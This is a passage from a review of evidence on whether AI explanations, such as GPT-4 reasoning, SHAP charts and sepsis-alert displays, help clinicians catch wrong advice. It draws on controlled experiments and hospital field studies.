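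An earlier experiment by the same group did include advice without an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients they saw only an AI's suggested doses, and for others they also saw a simple list of important features. The AI strongly influenced prescriptions, but adding the list didn't increase its influence.

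That result differs from the one for blood orders, where the SHAP chart seemed to increase acceptance, at least among senior doctors. The type of decision may matter, because intensive-care doctors adjust these doses every day and may have firm habits, while a surgeon may be less sure how much blood to order. Neither experiment shows that a factor list helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

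The most informative experiment with written explanations concerns diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed in an answer instead of choosing from a list. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, by now an old model, in one of three forms:

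- A standard answer, with a single diagnosis and little or no explanation (24 radiologists).
- A differential diagnosis, with five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and a short justification for each (30 radiologists).
- Step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis (23 radiologists).

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. The table's ranges for following advice separate the results for answers with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. For the differential diagnosis, "following" means giving the first diagnosis on the list.

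| | Standard answer | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Right answers followed | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Wrong answers followed | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

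Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who got the standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is some of the best evidence that a written explanation can improve diagnosis, because both groups had AI advice and the participants were specialists.

But the two groups didn't get the same advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each answer and explanation was correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning (*P* = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where the correctness of GPT-4's answer and explanation was the same in all three forms. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the standard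 answer, a difference that was not significant. They note that this second check leaves out cases in which the advice might have made more of a difference.

They conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The figures for wrong answers don't support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong answers when they saw the reasoning, near the top of the range for the standard answer.

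### The break-even condition with measured figures

The break-even condition is (1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *o*, where *a* is the accuracy of the advice, *c* is the extra share of wrong advice that clinicians correct, and *o* is the extra share of right advice that they overturn. Spitzer and colleagues' percentages and group sizes can be used to calculate one figure for right answers and one for wrong answers in each group.

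| | Standard answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 88.9% | 92.4% | +3.5 points |
| Wrong answers followed | 28.3% | 30.4% | +2.1 points |

Radiologists overturned fewer right answers when they saw the reasoning, so *o* is −3.5 points. They also rejected fewer wrong answers. If we assume for now that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right diagnosis, *c* is −2.1 points. For a system with 80% accuracy, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × −2.1, or −0.4, and the right side is 0.8 × −3.5, or −2.8. The left side is larger, so the condition holds, and seeing the reasoning improves the radiologists' accuracy by about 2.4 points. The next table applies the same changes to systems of different accuracy.

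| Accuracy of the advice | Additional right answers followed per 1,000 patients | Additional wrong answers followed | Net change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| 60% | 21 | 8 | +13 |
| 80% | 28 | 4 | +24 |
| 95% | 33 | 1 | +32 |

An explanation that simply makes clinicians more likely to follow advice becomes more useful as the system becomes more accurate, whereas one that works by exposing errors becomes less useful. On these figures, the first kind does harm only if the advice is right less than about 38% of the time. That threshold would be higher if following a wrong answer did more damage than rejecting a right one.

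The 2.4 points are much less than the 7.2 that Spitzer and colleagues measured, mainly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned (80% against 75%). Radiologists who saw the standard answer followed correct advice in 66.7% of all their cases (88.9% of 75%), and those who saw the reasoning did so in 73.9% (92.4% of 80%). This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole advantage, so radiologists must have reached correct diagnoses despite wrong advice in about the same share of cases in both groups.

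The table may understate the benefit of the reasoning. Radiologists who saw it had four wrong answers to correct instead of five, so to reach the same share they must have found the right diagnosis for a larger fraction of them. This means *c* could be positive. But the two sets of wrong answers came from partly different patients, and those four may have been easier to correct.

There is also very little evidence on wrong advice. The reasoning group made 92 decisions about wrong answers, so the 2.1-point difference is about two decisions. The 3.5-point difference for right answers could easily be due to chance as well. Step-by-step reasoning probably helped, mostly because GPT-4 gave better answers and radiologists accepted more of them, but nobody knows whether it helped radiologists catch mistakes.

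### Lay people and primary care physicians

Language models could write explanations for both patients and doctors, but the two groups may respond differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes four displays: a prediction with its confidence, similar images, a heat map, and a plain-language explanation from a language model.

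According to the preprint, the written explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but helped experienced physicians in both cases. If so, a written explanation of a wrong AI answer can help people who know enough to judge it and mislead those who don't.

The result for physicians is less certain than the result for lay people. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2026, and a Japanese summary on TechFeed reports that written explanations were harmful for primary care physicians. This contradicts the preprint on the point that matters most for clinicians' use of explanations. The summary gives the wrong lead author, so it may be wrong about this too, but the preprint's claim about physicians should not be given much weight until someone resolves the conflict.

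The same experiments also found a benefit unrelated to explanations. Advice from a model whose accuracy was balanced across skin tones made people more accurate and reduced the differences in diagnosis between patients with lighter and darker skin.

### Explanations in conversational systems

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners in China to diagnose 40 patients with lung lesions, choosing from three options for each. A conversational AI suggested a diagnosis and gave its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the AI's suggestion was wrong.

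The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% with flowcharts to 97.3% with decision trees. There was little room for an effect, because the practitioners made only about 31 mistakes in 880 diagnoses. They were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Either the AI's mistakes were easy to spot or the cases themselves were easy.

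The format did affect time and trust. With decision trees, practitioners averaged 79 seconds per case when the AI was more reliable, the fastest of the four formats, and 107 seconds when it was less reliable. With tables, the average rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that practitioners spent the additional time checking, which is plausible, but they didn't test whether the checking caught more errors. Highlighted text was the most trusted format and the favourite of eight practitioners, but it was neither the fastest nor the most accurate. Since everyone saw an explanation, the experiment can't show whether any format was better than no explanation.

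Barbu and colleagues compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of charts. Both used the same SHAP values and counterfactuals to explain the same model, a small decision tree that predicts heart disease and was right for 80% of test patients. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers excluded five because of signs that they had used AI to answer or had otherwise not done the task properly. The remaining five, most of them students, answered questions about the model and didn't diagnose anyone.

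One question was which feature had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With the assistant, four of the five participants answered correctly. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. They confused the two because the dashboard showed system-level information beside the case-level explanation. A test with five people is too small to show which interface is better in general, but a developer could easily use the same confusing layout in a real product.

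The assistant caused a different confusion, with one participant thinking that its language model, Gemini, had made the prediction. Someone who believes this may judge the prediction by how well the assistant writes. Gemini actually only chose which calculation to run. The software then put the result into a fixed template without showing it to Gemini, so Gemini couldn't misreport a SHAP value. This is a useful safeguard against invented explanations, but the answer is still only as faithful as SHAP itself.

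### Persuasion or better judgement

An explanation can increase accuracy by persuading clinicians to follow the advice more often, or by helping them tell good advice from bad. We can separate these effects by measuring how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice, because persuasion raises both rates while better judgement widens the gap between them.

For the radiologists, the gap was 60.6 points with the standard answer and 62.0 with the reasoning. Both figures for following advice rose while the gap hardly changed, so there is little sign of better judgement. The differential diagnosis seems to have made the gap much smaller, but its first diagnosis was wrong more often, and those cases may also have been harder for radiologists.

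A better test is to vary the quality of the explanation and keep the advice the same. If clinicians use the reasons, a bad explanation should make them more suspicious. Spitzer and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test, because GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning. Radiologists followed 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning and 91% of those that came with correct reasoning. They may have recognised the right diagnosis without needing the reasons, but the faulty reasoning didn't deter them from accepting it.

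Nagendran and colleagues cite a more direct experiment with non-clinicians. Advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. The participants may have taken any explanation as a sign that the advice was good. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations didn't stop clinicians from following intentionally poor recommendations.

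Few experiments on clinicians could distinguish whether explanations helped them judge advice or just persuaded them to accept it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, of which only 13 reported results separately for right and wrong advice. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In one of the three, clinicians also accepted more right advice, as persuasion would produce. Only one other study found that explanations increased acceptance of right advice. This improved accuracy, but either better judgement or persuasion could explain it.

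Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for measuring how much clinicians rely on AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust used mainly self-reports. Barbu and colleagues cite an experiment with 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

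A better experiment would randomly assign clinicians to receive the same right and wrong advice alone, with a real explanation, or with a placebo explanation. For our patient, the placebo might be a paragraph of the same length that described his symptoms and mentioned that the system had considered them, without linking any of them to pneumonia. If the placebo changed clinicians' decisions as much as the real explanation did, the effect would not be due to the reasons in the explanation. None of the experiments above included a placebo group.

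### Asking for the clinician's diagnosis first

Hiding the AI's advice until clinicians have recorded their own diagnosis might reduce over-reliance. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, both lay people and physicians did worse when the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion first. But two other findings count against delaying the advice. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians performed better overall when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy, while suggestions that came after physicians had formed a hypothesis made little difference.

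These findings may be compatible. A physician who has committed to a diagnosis is harder to persuade, which protects her from wrong advice but also makes right advice less useful. The break-even condition applies to this remedy as well as to explanations. Suppose that recording her own diagnosis first leads a physician to correct another 10% of wrong advice and overturn another 2% of right advice. This would improve accuracy only if the system was right less than about 83% of the time, and with a more accurate system she would do better to see the advice first.

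Recording her own estimate first also lets our physician combine her 40% with the system's 60%. If she sees the 60% first, it will probably influence how she reads the fever and the low oxygen, and she will no longer have an independent opinion to combine with it. Making her own estimate first takes more time, however. Kraft and colleagues' sleep scorers took longer when they worked alone and then used the AI as a check.

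Choosing a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't guarantee that physicians will resist dangerous advice. Physicians in a study by Nagendran and colleagues did this, and their final fluid doses were still about as close to the AI's unsafe recommendations as to its safe ones.

### Alternatives, counterarguments and wording

Another remedy is to show more than one side, which a differential diagnosis seems to do by naming other diseases the patient might have. The FDA also normally expects diagnostic software to give one under its exemption. Radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis still followed between 63% and 80% of the wrong first diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

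Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. That could explain the errors made when the list omitted the right diagnosis, but not why radiologists preferred a wrong diagnosis listed first when the right one was further down. The order of the list may have influenced them more than the justifications did.

A list of alternatives is different from evidence against the favoured diagnosis. For our patient, evidence against pneumonia might be his normal heart rate and an old scar where the shadow appears on the X-ray. A SHAP chart includes some of this evidence, but only for inputs the model used. The 10-participant experiment that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis had encouraging results, but none of the written explanations in the experiments above set out a case against the system's own answer.

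Showing clinicians an argument against the system's advice could do harm if the system is accurate. At 90% accuracy, for every additional percentage point of right advice that clinicians overturned, they would have to correct nine additional percentage points of wrong advice to break even. A language model can also write a convincing argument against almost any diagnosis, even without good reason to doubt it. It would be safer to show counterarguments only for the types of patients that the system often misdiagnoses, if developers can identify them.

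Simpler changes might help too. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more often when it gave an instruction than when it presented the same information neutrally. "Probability of pneumonia 60%" should therefore produce less over-reliance than "treat for pneumonia", though it may also lead physicians to ignore more good advice. In another study, showing the AI's confidence improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when that confidence was high, possibly because they stopped checking.

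The evidence for training as a remedy is poor. Jackson and colleagues report that educational interventions didn't change participants' trust in AI. Studies of whether people who know more about AI make better decisions with it found either no effect or a harmful one. Lack and colleagues want training to warn clinicians against asking language models for reasons, but they would first have to show that the warning changes what clinicians do.

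## Deployed systems: what products show and how clinicians use it

In most experiments, researchers show an explanation to clinicians who have agreed to take part. In a hospital, the product may not include an explanation, and if it does, a busy clinician may never look at it.

### What imaging products display

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (*The clinician-AI interface*, 2023) surveyed AI products that the FDA had cleared to help clinicians interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products. They used each product's summary in the FDA's databases to record where the product fits into a clinician's work and what it displays.

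Triage software made up 59% of the products. It flags suspicious scans so that a clinician reads them sooner, but does not mark the image. Another 19% were detection products, which mark suspicious areas while the clinician reads the scan. The rest gave a score or category to help with diagnosis, except for one application that interpreted the image without a clinician.

Of the 104 products, the largest group gave no explanation, mainly because triage products do not offer any. The explanations that were given usually marked a location, such as with a box or a heat map. Five products described the finding in words, for example as "round", five measured it, and one showed similar images from its training data. None used counterfactuals. At most 11 products, or about 11%, therefore offered an explanation other than a location.

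The kind of product a radiologist gets also depends on the disease. McNamara and colleagues found 14 products for breast cancer, covering triage, detection and diagnosis, and 14 for bleeding inside the skull, all for triage.

A triage product's lack of explanation may do little harm if a clinician reads every scan anyway, since the flag changes only the reading order. But the FDA has had to remind health care providers that triage products for blocked brain arteries are not for diagnosis and cannot rule out a blockage. A clinician who treats a missing flag as a negative result is using the product for diagnostic advice, without any of the information that should come with such advice.

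In their survey, McNamara and colleagues worked mainly from summaries rather than the screens hospitals use, and they excluded image-processing products that the FDA does not class as aids to detection, diagnosis or triage. The counts stop in October 2023, so they describe an older generation of American products. Still, the pattern fits the incentives under US law, since a developer cannot exempt image-reading software from device regulation by explaining its output.

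### A location, a score and a reason

Vendors can describe quite different displays as explanations. The table gives invented examples of what a chest X-ray product might show on screen for our 71-year-old.

| On the screen | What it tells the physician | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Read this scan first" | The software suspects something | What it suspects, where and why |
| A box over the lower right lung | Where the suspicious area is | Why the area looks suspicious |
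| "Pneumonia 60%" | How strongly the software suspects pneumonia | What raised or lowered the score |
| "Hazy area, 4 cm across" | What the area looks like | Whether the haziness or the size affected the score |
| "Without the hazy area, the score would be 30%" | How much the area affected the score | Whether the hazy area is pneumonia |

Only the last entry gives a reason for the output. McNamara and colleagues count boxes and measurements as explanations because they can help a clinician understand a prediction and decide whether to trust it. This is a sensible way to classify what appears on a screen, but a detection product's task is to find suspicious areas, so its box is the prediction itself. A separate program might have measured the hazy area, in which case "4 cm" could be correct without having contributed to the 60%.

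A hospital that wants reasons for a system's output should therefore ask what clinicians can learn from the display. Asking whether the product includes explainability is too vague, because a vendor could truthfully say yes for nearly every row of the table.

### OncoFlow's layers of explanation

OncoFlow, which advises the teams of specialists who meet to plan cancer treatment, offers several kinds of explanation together. It was one of four products to complete the pilot phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock. It recommends treatments and does not diagnose, but a diagnostic adviser could use the same design. One part extracts facts such as tumour size from pathology and radiology reports. Another finds the relevant passages in treatment guidelines and suggests what to do.

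| Layer | What the clinician gets | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability statement | A written account of how the system works | Anything about this patient |
| Reasoning | Steps from the patient's details to the suggestion | Whether those steps produced the suggestion |
| Guideline passages | Text that supports the treatment | Whether the software read the patient's reports correctly |
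| SHAP and LIME charts | Which words or findings most affected the output | Whether the treatment suits the patient |

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how the developers tested the software on breast cancer, using 9,000 pathology and 3,000 radiology reports from a London hospital trust. The best version extracted clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy, found the relevant passages in two sets of guidelines with 92% accuracy, and matched every drug protocol correctly.

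These figures show why a guideline passage is not enough. Suppose the software misreads a report and records a tumour as HER2-positive, meaning it has a large amount of a protein that certain drugs target. The guideline passage would be genuine and the reasoning would follow from it, but the recommended treatment would be wrong. The team could catch the error by comparing OncoFlow's summary of the patient with the original report.

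The developers had expected simpler programs to be easier to explain and language models to be better at the task. The simple program, which used fixed rules to find facts in text, handled dates and numbers but performed poorly on anything that required linking several statements. Interpretability therefore does seem to reduce accuracy when software has to read free text, unlike in many of the comparisons on tabular data. But the case study gives no comparable score for how well each program's output could be explained, so it tests only the accuracy half of the expected trade-off.

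OncoFlow's developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, three were satisfied with a brief summary, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that detailed reasoning would take a long time to review at first, but that the burden would shrink as teams got used to the tool. Teams could also get faster because they stop reading the reasoning. The developers tested OncoFlow in a simulated setting, so the results do not show which would happen in a real meeting with a long list of patients.

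### Three radiology departments with unexplained tools

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied what happens when clinicians get advice without reasons. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. All three departments used neural networks that had done well in published tests but gave no reasons for individual results. The radiologists always formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's.

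| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main images | CT scan with many thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes over areas classed as malignant | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| How radiologists checked it | Examined each circle at several settings and compared earlier scans | Took a brief second look | Looked again at the X-ray and the textbook |
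| What they did with it | Regularly used it in the final diagnosis | Mostly set it aside | Rarely changed their opinion |

In all three departments, the AI and the radiologist disagreed in most cases. Only the lung radiologists had a reliable way to deal with this, a kind of checking that Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation". When the tool circled three areas that one of them had not marked, he examined each, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third. Another radiologist put a case aside when the tool failed to load, phoned a technician to ask for the results, and reluctantly finished the diagnosis without them.

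The breast radiologists quickly dismissed most of the marks. One could not see how a marked area differed from normal tissue elsewhere in the image and said, "I have no idea what it's thinking." They also tended to ignore the tool when it did not mark an area that worried them, because they would not cancel a biopsy over a missing mark.

The bone-age radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool, but they could not understand how it arrived at figures such as 11 years and 8 months, when their textbook shows standard images only at yearly intervals. They wondered whether the tool was using the fingers or the wrist, which radiologists weigh differently. A heat map might have helped. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the algorithm could produce one, but the hospital's version did not include that feature.

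A survey of products would probably count the lung and breast tools as offering explanations, because both marked a location, but the radiologists who used them found both opaque. A location was enough in the lung department because the radiologists could judge whether the circled spot was a nodule, for example by checking neighbouring slices to see if it was a blood vessel. Breast radiologists often could not tell whether a marked area was malignant, even after looking at it. The difference between the two cases may therefore have been whether clinicians could check the advice, rather than whether the software explained it.

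Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure also mattered, as did how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty and what other images they had. Each breast radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each on average. Taking another 30 seconds per patient to check the AI's marks properly would add 50 minutes to the day. Lung radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly but considered the extra time worthwhile. In all three departments, the AI took up time even in simple cases because it gave an opinion on every patient, whereas a radiologist asks a colleague only when she is in real doubt.

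The study cannot show which department handled its tool best. The researchers did not have full information about what happened to the patients, so the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore the advice. Because the study covered three departments in one hospital, it also cannot separate the effects of time, type of image and quality of the tool. But the lung department's experience does show that specialists can regularly use advice that comes without reasons.

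### Sepsis Watch and the nurses' calls

Emergency physicians have less time than radiologists to examine an unexplained result. At Duke University Hospital, a program called Sepsis Watch uses a neural network to estimate hourly how likely each emergency patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The program shows each patient as a coloured card (red for high risk, for example) but does not explain the colour. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the cards from outside the emergency department. If a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria, a nurse reads the patient's record and telephones the physician.

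The hospital gave its staff system-level information instead of case-level explanations. It trained the nurses in person and told physicians about the program at meetings and by email. Both groups learned how accurate the model was compared with other methods and saw examples in which it would have detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses, who used the program directly and received data on its success, trusted it more than the physicians did. Some physicians asked the nurses why a patient who did not look septic was at high risk, but the nurses could not answer because they saw only the colour.

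Nurses did have other information to offer. A nurse might mention that the patient had come in with a cough and that the physician had already ordered antibiotics, to show that she had read the record. This is useful, but a physician could easily mistake it for the model's reasons. It would then be a post hoc explanation, made up in good faith by a person who could not know whether it matched the model's actual reasons.

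One physician had come to think from experience that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, triggered Sepsis Watch, because a call seemed to follow an hour after each order. If so, the program was partly repeating the physician's own suspicion, much as the language model repeated the ambulance crew's impression of our patient. A faithful list of the most important findings would have shown this immediately, and a sentence in the training material could have explained it for every patient.

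Something similar seems to have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from another developer. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. As with the other shortcuts in this field, researchers found this by testing the whole model, not by reading explanations for individual patients.

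The lack of reasons at Duke may also have caused delays. Nurses were uncomfortable assessing a high-risk patient on minimal information, and they often waited for more to appear in the record before calling physicians. This used up some of the early warning the model was supposed to provide. Physicians complained that the calls interrupted them and often contained nothing new. The hospital later dropped the requirement to call physicians who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

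Even so, some physicians who did not trust a warning reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. A warning without reasons can still be useful if it only has to direct a clinician's attention. However, the physicians were describing their own behavior, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped design the program.

### TREWS and its starred findings

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, also warns clinicians about sepsis, but it does show contributing findings. Its page lists the measurements the model used, with the patient's values, and stars the most important measurements. On the same page, the physician confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until there is more information.

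To assign the stars, the program replaces the patient's values one at a time with the average for all patients, recalculates the risk each time, and ranks the findings by how much the risk changes. In the simplified pneumonia model with two findings, replacing our patient's fever with a normal temperature would lower the output by 30 points and replacing his low oxygen would lower it by 40, so oxygen would rank first.

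Like a counterfactual, this is faithful to the model but answers a narrow question. The two changes add up to 70 points, but the findings together raised the output by only 50, so the changes are not shares of the total. Showing stars instead of numbers avoids that confusion but hides how much each finding mattered. Because the ranking uses the size of the change, a star could apparently mark a finding that lowered the risk.

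Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. Competing demands on their time limited their use of the more advanced features, including the information on which findings were important. Most could not say how the model differed from an ordinary set of rules, and some wrongly believed it checked whether each measurement had crossed a threshold. The clinicians did not think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decision.

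Clinicians had other reasons to trust the system. They had seen how it behaved with different patients, colleagues had recommended it, and they could question its developers. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own. At the clinicians' request, the developers had also made the alerts easier to check by having the program wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending one, so that a physician could look for evidence at the bedside.

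This delay left less time for treatment, but Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians would probably reject alerts that came too early for them to verify. An explanation could give a physician grounds for acting before there was anything to see. However, when interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act that early, their suggestions included evidence from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

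### Why fewer deaths do not show that the explanations worked

Clinicians responded to most TREWS alerts. Henry and colleagues cite two years of data from five hospitals, in which the system produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues report response rates of 6% to 45% for most such systems. Staff in one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic Sepsis Model alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

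Clinicians also seem to have used their own judgement instead of simply accepting the alerts, since they confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. If they evaluated 89% of the alerts, they evaluated about 28,100 and did not confirm sepsis in roughly 17,400.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues that covered over 590,000 hospital visits. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it.

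This result cannot be attributed to the starred findings, because no group of clinicians got TREWS alerts without them. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians did not, and the same page with the same stars was available for both groups. Clinicians may also have responded faster to some kinds of patients or on quieter shifts, and both could affect survival.

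The interviews make it even less likely that the stars mattered much, because clinicians said they had little time for them. A physician may still have glanced at a starred result, found it helpful and forgotten it by the time of the interview. The eye-tracking experiment on unsafe doses showed that physicians are poor judges of which explanations they have looked at, but nobody measured where the TREWS users looked.

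Comparing TREWS with Sepsis Watch does not settle the question either.

| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for an individual warning | None | List of inputs, with the top ones starred |
| Who sees the warning first | A nurse outside the emergency department | The clinicians treating the patient |
| When it warns | Up to four hours before the patient meets the criteria | After a sign of organ dysfunction |
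| How clinicians learned about the system | In-person training for nurses; meetings and emails for physicians | Meetings, individual help and a feedback button |
| Clinicians' requests for reasons | Some physicians asked the nurses for them | Most were content without detail |

Sandhu and colleagues did not measure patients' outcomes, so their study has no figure to compare with the one for TREWS. If the two systems did affect patients differently, any of the differences in the first four rows could be responsible. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* makes the same point about TREWS and the Epic model, which differed in their training data, in what they predicted and in the support that hospitals provided. It describes the involvement of nurses and intensive-care doctors in designing TREWS as a major reason for that system's success.

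The last row is hard to interpret. Some physicians at Duke wanted explanations that their system did not provide, while clinicians using TREWS had explanations and made little use of them. Perhaps people stop asking for an explanation once they know they could look at one. But TREWS users could see signs of illness in the patient when the alert arrived, while physicians at Duke sometimes got a call about someone who looked well. Clinicians probably need an explanation more when they cannot see for themselves what the system is warning them about.

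### Whether anyone reads a language model's reasons

A language model's explanation takes longer to read than a few stars. If our patient's physician reads four words a second, a 200-word rationale would take her 50 seconds. A team that read a rationale of that length for each of 30 patients in a meeting would need 25 minutes for the reading alone.

A hospital can learn how clinicians use explanations from software records of how often they open the reasoning or a cited source, and how long they keep it open. If most views of a 200-word rationale lasted five seconds, clinicians would be skimming it at best. A long view is only weak evidence that a clinician read the rationale, since they might have turned away to answer the phone.

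The MHRA's pilot also tested SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer medical questions from the guidelines of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England. The developers asked it 436 questions. It produced no invented statements when it retrieved passages from the guidelines first, while a baseline model produced 23. But the version with retrieval left more out, and omissions are hard to spot by checking an answer.

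Clinicians who tried SmartGuideline felt that the guidelines themselves did not always represent diverse populations. Visible sources help here, because a physician can object to a guideline only if she knows the advice came from it. The test did not establish how much explanation clinicians need to trust such a system, but the amount seemed to depend on their medical knowledge, how well they knew the patient, and how comfortable they were with digital tools.

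Another project in the pilot, FAMOS, monitored AI products at two hospital sites and measured, among other things, how often staff agreed with the AI. At one site, it found a pattern of over-reliance, with contributing factors that included tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience. According to the MHRA report, there is no clear method yet for deciding how much agreement is too much.

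Combining the two kinds of records would help. If our physician agreed with 98% of an adviser's suggestions and never opened the reasons, the hospital would know that the reasons had not protected her from bad advice, but not whether she needed protection. To find that out, someone would have to check a sample of cases in which the advice turned out to be wrong.

An adviser that cites the patient's notes may soon be citing text that another program wrote. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes a second phase of the Airlock, from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven technologies that included AI for writing clinical notes. If such a program recorded something the patient never said, a physician who opened the source would still find a sentence that matched the adviser's rationale.

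### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Explanations can fail to help a clinician for four different reasons, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

| Failure | Example | How a hospital could find it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation supplied | The colour of a Sepsis Watch card | Look at the screen | Add one, or make the advice easier to check |
| Supplied but not read | Many of the stars in TREWS | Record openings and viewing times | Shorten it, or show it only when it matters |
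| Read but not usable | Marks on a mammogram | Watch clinicians and ask what they concluded | Answer the question they actually have |
| Read and misleading | A rationale that omits the ambulance crew's impression | Test faithfulness, then review decisions on wrong advice | Correct it or remove it |

A missing explanation is the easiest failure to find, and a rule requiring an explanation for every patient would fix it. But the product could then fail in another way listed further down the table. If the breast radiologists' tool had added a heat map to each mark, the radiologists would have had even more to look at in less than three minutes, and might have ignored the heat maps as well.

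When clinicians seldom read an explanation, it can do little good or harm. If an explanation would help them correct 40 more errors when they always read it, it will help them correct only eight when they read it for one patient in five. They will also wrongly overturn only a fifth as many right suggestions, so the break-even condition for accuracy gives the same result, but the effect is much smaller. Selective reading could change that result. Clinicians who opened the explanation for half of the wrong suggestions and only a tenth of the right ones would get much of the benefit with little of the harm, but they would need some independent sign that the advice was doubtful.

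An explanation can also be clear and faithful but still unusable. A breast radiologist could see exactly which tissue the tool had marked, but she needed to know how it differed from the similar tissue beside it. A SHAP chart showing which words in a report most affected OncoFlow's extraction would be more useful to a developer than to a surgeon deciding whether to operate. A more accurate explanation would not help such users, because the developer has chosen the wrong question to answer.

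Misleading explanations are the hardest to find in practice. None of the field studies above documents a clear case, but they were not designed to find one. A clinician misled by an explanation will usually agree with the system and feel confident, so in hospital records she will look the same as one who was rightly convinced. Researchers in the controlled experiments could tell the two apart because they knew which advice was wrong, which a hospital often learns only later, if at all.

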